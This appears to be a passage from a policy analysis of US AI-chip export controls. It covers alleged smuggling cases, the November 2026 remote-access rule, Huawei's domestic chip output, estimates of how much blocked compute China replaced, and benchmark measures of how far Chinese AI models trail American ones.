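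Megaspeed's early history raised questions about who was behind it. Chris McGuire, citing The New York Times, gives a chronology in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but then secured Alibaba as a major customer and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. C4ADS reports that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but if it was really a Chinese company, it would have needed a licence to buy the chips even if they never left Southeast Asia.

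The smuggling allegation rests mainly on missing chips. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told American officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 found empty server racks. The empty racks suggest that the chips had not been installed there, but they don't show where the chips went.

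Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips, but has not said how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the largest uncertain item in Epoch AI's list would disappear, and the alleged total would fall by about 40%. The 660,000 estimate would fall by less, because the model already included the possibility that none of the missing chips had reached China.

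However, two people told the news site The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped to arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed itself had bought. Epoch AI's list predates this allegation.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged several people connected to the Californian server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing them on to China. An indictment is stronger evidence than press reports, but it is not a finding of guilt.

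According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Elsewhere, the indictment says most of the servers went there. Estimates can therefore range from $510 million to $2.5 billion even within the best-documented case.

Grunewald points out that the buyer, reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run what it ordered. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Large clusters are easy to detect, so a seller or official who had asked where the buyer would plug in the servers could have noticed before they shipped that it had no cluster of that size.

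### The Senate hearing

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of this. The hearing followed a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

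Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, he said, and Nvidia was still investigating. He told the senators that the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had bought the chips and sold them on. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

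The hearing did not settle how many chips had gone to China. McGuire considers this the most important question and calls Huang's answers evasive. He also thinks the case revealed a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, whatever the company knew. Megaspeed was reportedly on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list from June 2025 but kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. If so, a supplier cannot cut off a suspicious buyer just by refusing to sell to it. The supplier must also track what its other customers do with the chips.

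### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts chip renting and took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

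The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is far fewer chips than are in the clusters that train leading models, but many more than someone needs to run a single copy of such a model. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are counted together when they share work as a single system.

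The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

There are two main exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence, as long as the shipments are reported monthly. The limit on renting exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. This second exemption could be hard to enforce, because a company such as ByteDance both recommends videos and develops AI models, and can use the same chips for either.

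Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese compute. Some businesses reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending the servers to the listed Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects.

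Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rental deals were legal. Chinese customers' access to rented chips was widely treated as lawful, but BIS may now consider some of those deals unlawful.

### Where demand may go next

The most obvious remaining gap is inside the United States. McGuire notes that American export controls do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies there, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are already the largest source of chips reaching China. If they are right, licences for five more countries would not close the largest route.

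Smugglers could also send more chips through other countries. C4ADS found some shipments that went through India, which is not among the five. The rule therefore depends partly on governments it does not cover, as well as those it does. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Malaysia began checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips. Singapore said it did not condone the use of its name to evade other countries' laws.

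Some customers who can no longer rent chips may go back to buying smuggled ones, as Tang and Tran had warned before the rule. A rise in smuggling would not necessarily mean the rule had failed. Suppose it ended all the renting in ChinaTalk's estimate, and smuggled chips replaced a fifth of the lost compute. Smuggling would rise by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third of Epoch AI's total, but Chinese companies would still have about 800,000 fewer than before. However, the smuggled chips would stay in China permanently, whereas the US government could have cut off access to the rented ones later.

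### Chips that report their location

Better evidence of where chips are would help catch smugglers and measure what they move. CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. Nvidia has since introduced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help identify and locate its chips. But Huang told the senators that some customers or countries might not accept it.

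The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips, with options including inspections, company statements, and "pings", signals that help establish a chip's location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

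Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of pings. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The same version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

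By November the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill by December 5, so American law did not yet require exported chips to have any location verification.

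Regular location checks might have resolved the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips in days, when it stayed open for about a year. They would also replace part of Epoch AI's guesswork about detection with data, at least for chips sold after the requirement began. They would not identify Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, because those chips are where their owner says they are.

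## Chips made in China

Washington can try to keep Nvidia chips away from Chinese companies, but it has far less influence over chips those companies buy at home. The main domestic supplier is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips. The partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) manufactures them. If American controls created this business, they may have replaced a supply that Washington could cut off with one it can't. The damage is much smaller if the business is small or would have grown anyway.

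### What it takes to make an AI chip

An AI chip needs a design, a factory that can make it, fast memory, a way to join the parts, and software that lets developers use it. A shortage of any of these limits how many useful chips a company can sell.

Chip design is probably Huawei's smallest problem. Nvidia's graphics processors can do many kinds of calculation, which suits developers who keep changing their models. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* describes how Huawei, Alibaba and a smaller firm, Cambricon, have instead turned to chips specialised for AI. These chips are less flexible but more efficient, and work best for running finished models.

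The hardest step is lithography, which prints the circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. The newest generations rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. SMIC was due to receive its first one in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). SMIC uses older machines and has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. It makes Huawei's AI chips at 7nm, a generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that SMIC is also running a pilot 5nm process on the older machines.

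An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024. In mid-2025, most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI chips was still bought abroad or smuggled in, according to AI Frontiers. The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, cannot buy EUV machines either. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has since begun developing its own memory.

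Packaging joins the memory to the processor's dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. CSIS lists advanced packaging among the areas of recent Chinese progress. Huawei hopes to make up for its lack of EUV machines with a related technique called LogicFolding, which stacks circuits instead of shrinking them. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the company says chips made this way could match the performance of TSMC's 1.4nm chips by 2031. These chips don't exist yet, and Huawei has a commercial interest in the forecast.

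Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei offers an alternative called CANN, but DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code to use it. Switching takes a lot of work the first time and much less afterwards.

The scarcest part determines how many chips Huawei can finish:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

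*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies that year. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so that would have been enough for 750,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit output to between 200,000 and 300,000. More lithography machines would not have increased output until the memory shortage eased.

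### How many chips Huawei makes

Other estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 were similar. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Nvidia expected to make four to five million.

Counting chips understates the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, because Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire therefore multiplied the number of chips by the performance of each. The case he calls the median uses assumptions at the high end of public estimates for Huawei, and a second case doubles the number of chips.

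| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The often-quoted estimate that Huawei produces 5% as much computing power as Nvidia is generous. In the median case, the figure was less than 3%, and it falls to 1% by 2027. It falls even though Huawei increases its chip output fivefold, because Nvidia is also expanding and each generation of its chips is much more powerful than the last. Huawei's published plans showed its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, with less processing power than its earlier 910C.

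The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result. Its estimates, which the Hudson Institute cites, put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 1% to 2% of the United States' total of about 6.89 million.

Huawei has moved faster than McGuire expected in some respects. According to Jordamøn, one version of the Ascend 950 entered mass production in April 2026, with a target of 750,000 chips by the end of the year. McGuire's median case for that series in 2026 was 500,000 chips, and his high case was a million. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. That version should now appear in early 2027, so McGuire's forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as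 powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 may be too high. But Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and even the high case in the table would leave it far behind Nvidia.

Some of Huawei's chips were only partly made in China. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC breached the controls by making nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei, on orders placed by a shell company. That was enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs, several times the number Huawei was expected to finish in 2025. McGuire suggests that most or even all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may contain these dies, and that performance dropped with the 950 because SMIC now has to make the dies.

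ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors looser controls, describes a more impressive recovery by Huawei (ITIF 2025). TSMC made the original Ascend 910 in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making a slightly better version. SMIC could evidently make such a chip, but it is unclear how many it made because of the Taiwanese dies. Any figure for Chinese chip production before 2026 may include many disguised imports.

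### A large share of a small market

Huawei looks much stronger in figures for the Chinese market. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50% of the AI chips sold in China in 2026. The Next Web reports a higher projection by the bank Morgan Stanley of about 86% for four Chinese companies, with Huawei at 62%, Cambricon at 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba at about 5% each.

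The two forecasts may not measure the same thing. Morgan Stanley's figures are for the "domestic AI accelerator market", which could mean every AI chip sold in China or only Chinese-made ones. TrendForce may also have expected more imports than China allowed.

The share also depends on whether one counts smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's median estimates of China's total compute, rather than one year's sales, show how much difference this makes:

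| What counts as the total | Chinese-made share |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 66% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 50% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 32% |

Chinese companies could therefore dominate legal sales while supplying only a third of the compute that Chinese developers use.

Huawei can have a large share of the legal Chinese market but a tiny share of world capacity if that market is small. Suppose Huawei produces 3% as much computing power as Nvidia and supplies 60% of the legal Chinese market. The whole market then equals 5% of Nvidia's output (3% divided by 60%). Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies would now be buying the equivalent of 20% of Nvidia's output without the controls, the legal market is a quarter of the size it would have been.

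By the same numbers, Chinese firms would have replaced only about 25% of the lost compute, even if they made every chip in that market and would have made none without the controls. This estimate depends heavily on how much China would have bought. If it would have bought only 10% of Nvidia's output, the offset could be as high as 50%.

Chinese demand might not have been so high. AI Frontiers mentions press reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips were unused, often in badly run data centres that state-owned companies had built. The controls may have encouraged such companies to buy chips for political reasons. American cloud companies also spend about seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get enough chips, though they may also have less to spend.

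Most Chinese companies are probably short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that compute is its biggest constraint, and Jordamøn reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba raised the price of Ascend chips by about 20%. Idle chips in a provincial data centre are of little use to a developer that needs thousands of good chips in one place.

Revenue figures also suggest that Huawei has not filled the gap. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 from selling one chip, the cut-down H20, to China. Huawei would therefore roughly match those sales two years later, after enormous growth in global AI spending.

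Market share also gives Huawei money for research and makes developers more willing to write software for its chips. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese chip designer, rose nearly 2,000% in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Growth from such a small base adds little compute now, but it may help produce a stronger competitor later.

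### Did the controls create the industry?

China was already trying to replace foreign chips under a 2014 national policy, which has since received an estimated $150 billion in public money. China aimed for its companies to supply 70% of the country's chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30%.

The Chinese government subsidized chip factories and for decades pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but companies mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. CSIS argues that the controls changed this by giving every buyer a reason to fear losing its foreign supplier. A company that expects to be cut off will accept a worse chip, help the maker improve it and adapt its own software to it.

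Sales of chipmaking machines in China give some support to this argument. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms supplied 10% to 15% of the machines sold there. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. It reached 40% for machines that etch chips or deposit thin films, two of the main steps in chipmaking. Most of these machines probably make older kinds of chips, so the figures don't show that China can replace the equipment needed for the best AI chips.

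The opposing argument is that China's chip industry would be larger today without the controls. According to AI Frontiers, if SMIC had received its EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more, the Chinese government would have invested more, and SMIC might have overtaken Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. CXMT would also have found it easier to make high-bandwidth memory. Instead, China was a marginal producer in 2025 and still depended heavily on foreign dies and memory.

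This alternative history is plausible but optimistic about SMIC. Without controls, Huawei could have stayed with TSMC, and other Chinese designers would have had little reason to choose a less experienced manufacturer. SMIC would have needed very low prices or government pressure to win their business. Still, SMIC would have had the machines to make competitive chips, and it does not have those machines now.

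Both arguments can be right because they concern different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increased demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limited how many chips Huawei could make. The controls probably caused much of the shift in market share, and they probably also left China with less capacity to make advanced chips than it would otherwise have had.

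### Beijing turns down Nvidia

By 2025 the Chinese government was helping to keep American chips out of China. Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H20 chips and built systems around them before the US government restricted sales that April. When the US allowed sales again that summer, the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

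The H200 met the same resistance, although it has more than six times the H20's processing power. American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in January 2026 Chinese customs officers were told to block the chip, according to Jordamøn. The two governments' rules also conflicted, because Washington required the chips to stay inside China while Beijing told companies to restrict their Nvidia purchases to operations abroad. Brookings reports that by mid-May no Chinese company had bought an H200.

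Some chips may have arrived since then. Nash (2026) writes in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the Trump administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, though the approved chips may not have been delivered. Grunewald's November figures imply that fewer than about 45,000 H200s had entered mainland China. McGuire had warned that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more new computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028.

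Brookings offers several reasons for Beijing's refusal. Officials had learned from the H20 that Washington could withdraw a chip as soon as Chinese companies depended on it. They may be willing to accept weaker AI models for a few years in return for a strong chip industry, as they accepted a worse payment system while protecting China UnionPay from Visa and Mastercard. Mastercard did not process a domestic payment in China until 2024. Officials may also care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model, and cheaper domestic chips can be good enough for that.

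McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get something better. Washington then offered the H200, which fits his explanation. China refused that too, which makes the explanation less convincing, although it could still be holding out for Blackwell chips.

Beijing's policy suggests that China would keep replacing American chips with its own even if Washington lifted every restriction on sales. The Chinese government would probably still reserve part of the market for Huawei. The earlier restrictions may well have caused Beijing's distrust of American chips, but removing them won't necessarily undo it. Approving H200 sales has therefore given Washington less influence than it hoped for and Chinese companies less compute than critics feared.

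Chinese tech companies are still interested in Nvidia's chips. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, they get more compute from chips rented abroad than from Chinese-made ones, though Brookings considers their use of American chips in other countries too small to show real dependence. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not rely on it for chips. If Beijing freely allowed imports, many of Huawei's customers would probably buy Nvidia chips again.

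### How equipment controls support chip controls

Restricting AI chips affects China's own chip industry differently from restricting the machines that make them. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to China but allowed it to buy any chipmaking machine, Chinese manufacturers would have eager customers and the equipment to serve them, and could replace most of the lost supply within several years. If it restricted only the machines, Chinese factories would stay behind foreign ones, but Chinese developers could import all the AI chips they wanted.

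Together, the two restrictions cut off chip imports and slow the development of Chinese-made replacements. The 2006 permanganate rule took a similar approach by covering both the original chemical and its substitute. According to AI Frontiers, equipment controls also give Washington bargaining power because they keep Chinese companies wanting American chips. That bargaining power is weaker when Beijing won't let the companies buy them.

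Equipment controls can also prompt China to develop substitutes. According to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers are removing American machines from their production lines, and scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. Controls on equipment do not stop experienced people from changing employers, a problem similar to that of the German experts who helped Iraq with centrifuges. A working prototype is still a long way from a machine that can print millions of chips reliably. CSIS's earlier analysis, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, concluded that controls could at best slow Huawei and SMIC, not stop them.

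The present rules still allow SMIC to expand somewhat without EUV. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that the rules let certain foreign tools and materials reach the factories that make Huawei's AI chips. SMIC plans to double its 7nm capacity in 2026 using older machines, according to Jordamøn. If Huawei can get enough memory, that extra capacity could directly increase AI chip production.

### The MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act

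The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would close some of these gaps. It would give allies with large chip industries, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with American ones (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American restrictions to their companies' equipment. The bill also covers servicing, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Restricting servicing could have an effect sooner than banning new sales, since machines already in China need spare parts and skilled maintenance.

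The Netherlands, where ASML is based, opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the proposal went "way too far" and that if it passed, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, said Europe's existing controls were effective and had no leaks. But he was describing compliance with the current rules, while the bill's supporters want to restrict sales those rules allow.

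The dispute could weaken the controls. American pressure worked in 2019 and 2023 because the Dutch government agreed to restrict ASML's sales. A government that feels coerced may enforce the rules less willingly or refuse to adopt new ones. The United States cannot replace ASML's machines with its own.

The AI Overwatch Act, which covers chips rather than chipmaking machines, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review, according to Faisal. Trump had already declined to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, so the ban's main immediate effect would be to stop him or his officials from reversing that decision during that period.

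Both acts, like the Chip Security Act, still depended on the annual defence bill on December 5, 2026, and the Dutch government was trying to have the MATCH Act removed from the bill.

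## Whether less compute has meant less capable models

Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips have replaced part of the supply that American controls cut off. The remaining shortfall matters only if it has left Chinese companies with worse AI models than they would otherwise have, or too few chips to run good models widely.

### How much of the lost compute China replaced

Epoch AI's smuggling figures allow a rough calculation of the offset share for chips. They imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers had brought in another 660,000, by Epoch's estimate. That was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

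Suppose that without controls China would have held 20% of that stock, or 4.4 million. This is only an assumption, though it is close to China's former share of Nvidia's revenue. Suppose also that Chinese factories would have made just as many chips anyway. With no smuggling, China would have been 3.2 million short (4.4 million minus 1.2 million). Smuggling cut the shortfall to 2.54 million:

offset share = 1 − (2.54 ÷ 3.2) = 21%

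If the controls caused some of China's domestic production, those chips are substitutes too and the offset share rises. The table varies both assumptions.

| China's share of the world's stock without controls | Controls caused no domestic output | Controls caused 300,000 | Controls caused 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 74% | 79% |
| 15% | 31% | 40% | 47% |
| 20% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| 30% | 12% | 17% | 21% |

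The last column is possible because Chinese companies may well have made half of the 1.2 million or more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least by the rated speed of its chips.

China's assumed share without controls affects the offset most, moving it from 12% to 66% in the first column. The uncertainty about smuggling matters almost as much. With a 20% share and no extra domestic output, the offset is 9% at the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range and 50% at the high end. A high offset can also mean that the controls caused only a small reduction to offset. In the 10% row, China ended up only 340,000 H100-equivalents short of what it would have had without controls.

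The result also depends on what counts as a substitute. China imported the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Counting these as substitutes raises the central estimate from 21% to 26%. Epoch AI leaves out chips rented abroad. Adding all of the roughly one million that ChinaTalk estimates would raise the central estimate from 21% to 53%, though Chinese companies would have rented some of them anyway.

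Prices offer another way to estimate how much compute China would have had without the controls. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay 60% more for compute because of the controls. If they had spent the same money at the lower price, they would have had about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's stock. On that estimate, smuggling replaced 37% of the compute that the controls blocked. But the companies might have spent more if they could buy freely.

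Even China's actual share is uncertain. The figure is 8.5% in this example, about 10% in an analysis of customs records listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and about 15% according to the AI Futures Project.

Estimates for 2026 vary even more. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* (Hwang, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress, which expected that if the United States exported no chips, it would gain 21 to 49 times as much newly made compute as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, that ratio could fall to 1.2. The lower figure reflects what China could buy, but Beijing has since rejected the H200.

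Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, wants analysts to build an input-output model, which traces how a shortage in one industry affects the industries that buy from it. Grunewald replied that the data for such a model probably don't exist. Very little is known about which companies rent which chips from which cloud providers, or how many, and nobody has good figures on how readily buyers switch when one source becomes more expensive. Data on chip sales have improved but still include little about who the buyers are.

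### How a compute gap becomes a time lag

A model's capability depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Efficiency rises as researchers find better training methods, model designs and data, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

However, efficiency also helps whoever is ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can get more from the compute it already has, so those with the most compute can reach capabilities no one has reached before. If efficiency improves tenfold, a small company can train a model that only the leader could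 afford before, while the leader can train one that would previously have taken ten times as many chips.

How far behind a developer with fewer chips stays depends on how fast its effective compute grows, meaning its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a leading developer's compute and a follower's both grow at that rate, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, their effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 14 months behind, and one with a twentieth would be only four months further behind. If efficiency only doubled each year, the follower with a tenth would be 17 months behind.

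The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the controls may have delayed China. If China would have held 20% of the world's stock without them, it would have had 2.4 times as much compute as it did. At the faster growth rate, that difference amounts to a delay of about five months. The delay would be one month if China would have held only 10%, and seven or eight months if it would have held 30%. These figures assume that the quality of a country's best models follows its total compute, which is only approximately true.

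They also assume that better methods help large and small developers equally. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that some methods work better at large scale. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves proportionally more compute as training runs grow. If a new method made a small developer's training twice as efficient and the leader's four times as efficient, a tenfold advantage in compute would become a twentyfold advantage in effective compute without either developer buying a chip.

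If many improvements work this way, developers with few chips gain less from them than average figures suggest. But a shortage also gives developers a strong reason to find methods that save compute, and they can more easily try risky ideas because they lose less when a training run fails.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to around the start of 2026, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

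The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used item response theory, a method developed for exams, which estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together:

probability that a model solves a task = σ(θ − δ)

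The function σ turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. A model therefore gains more credit for solving hard tasks than it would under a simple average.

DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a much smaller lag of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks, as a selection of CAISI's results shows:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
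|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek did well on familiar mathematics and science tests but far worse on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's own report had left out. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, so it may not be neutral, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern among open-weight models generally. They were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

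News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence reported a "record-low" 6% for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, also as a record low. These figures evidently come from different measures. A small percentage can also hide a large difference in ability, since DeepSeek was only three points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but 34 points behind on PortBench.

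In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some coding tests. Earlier estimates had put China six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to everyday work and short coding tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines that also included earlier models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

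These gaps are backward-looking. They measure how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current level. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's best American level. scaling01 expected the two fastest-improving Chinese developers to need eight to nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one when the leader has recently sped up, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

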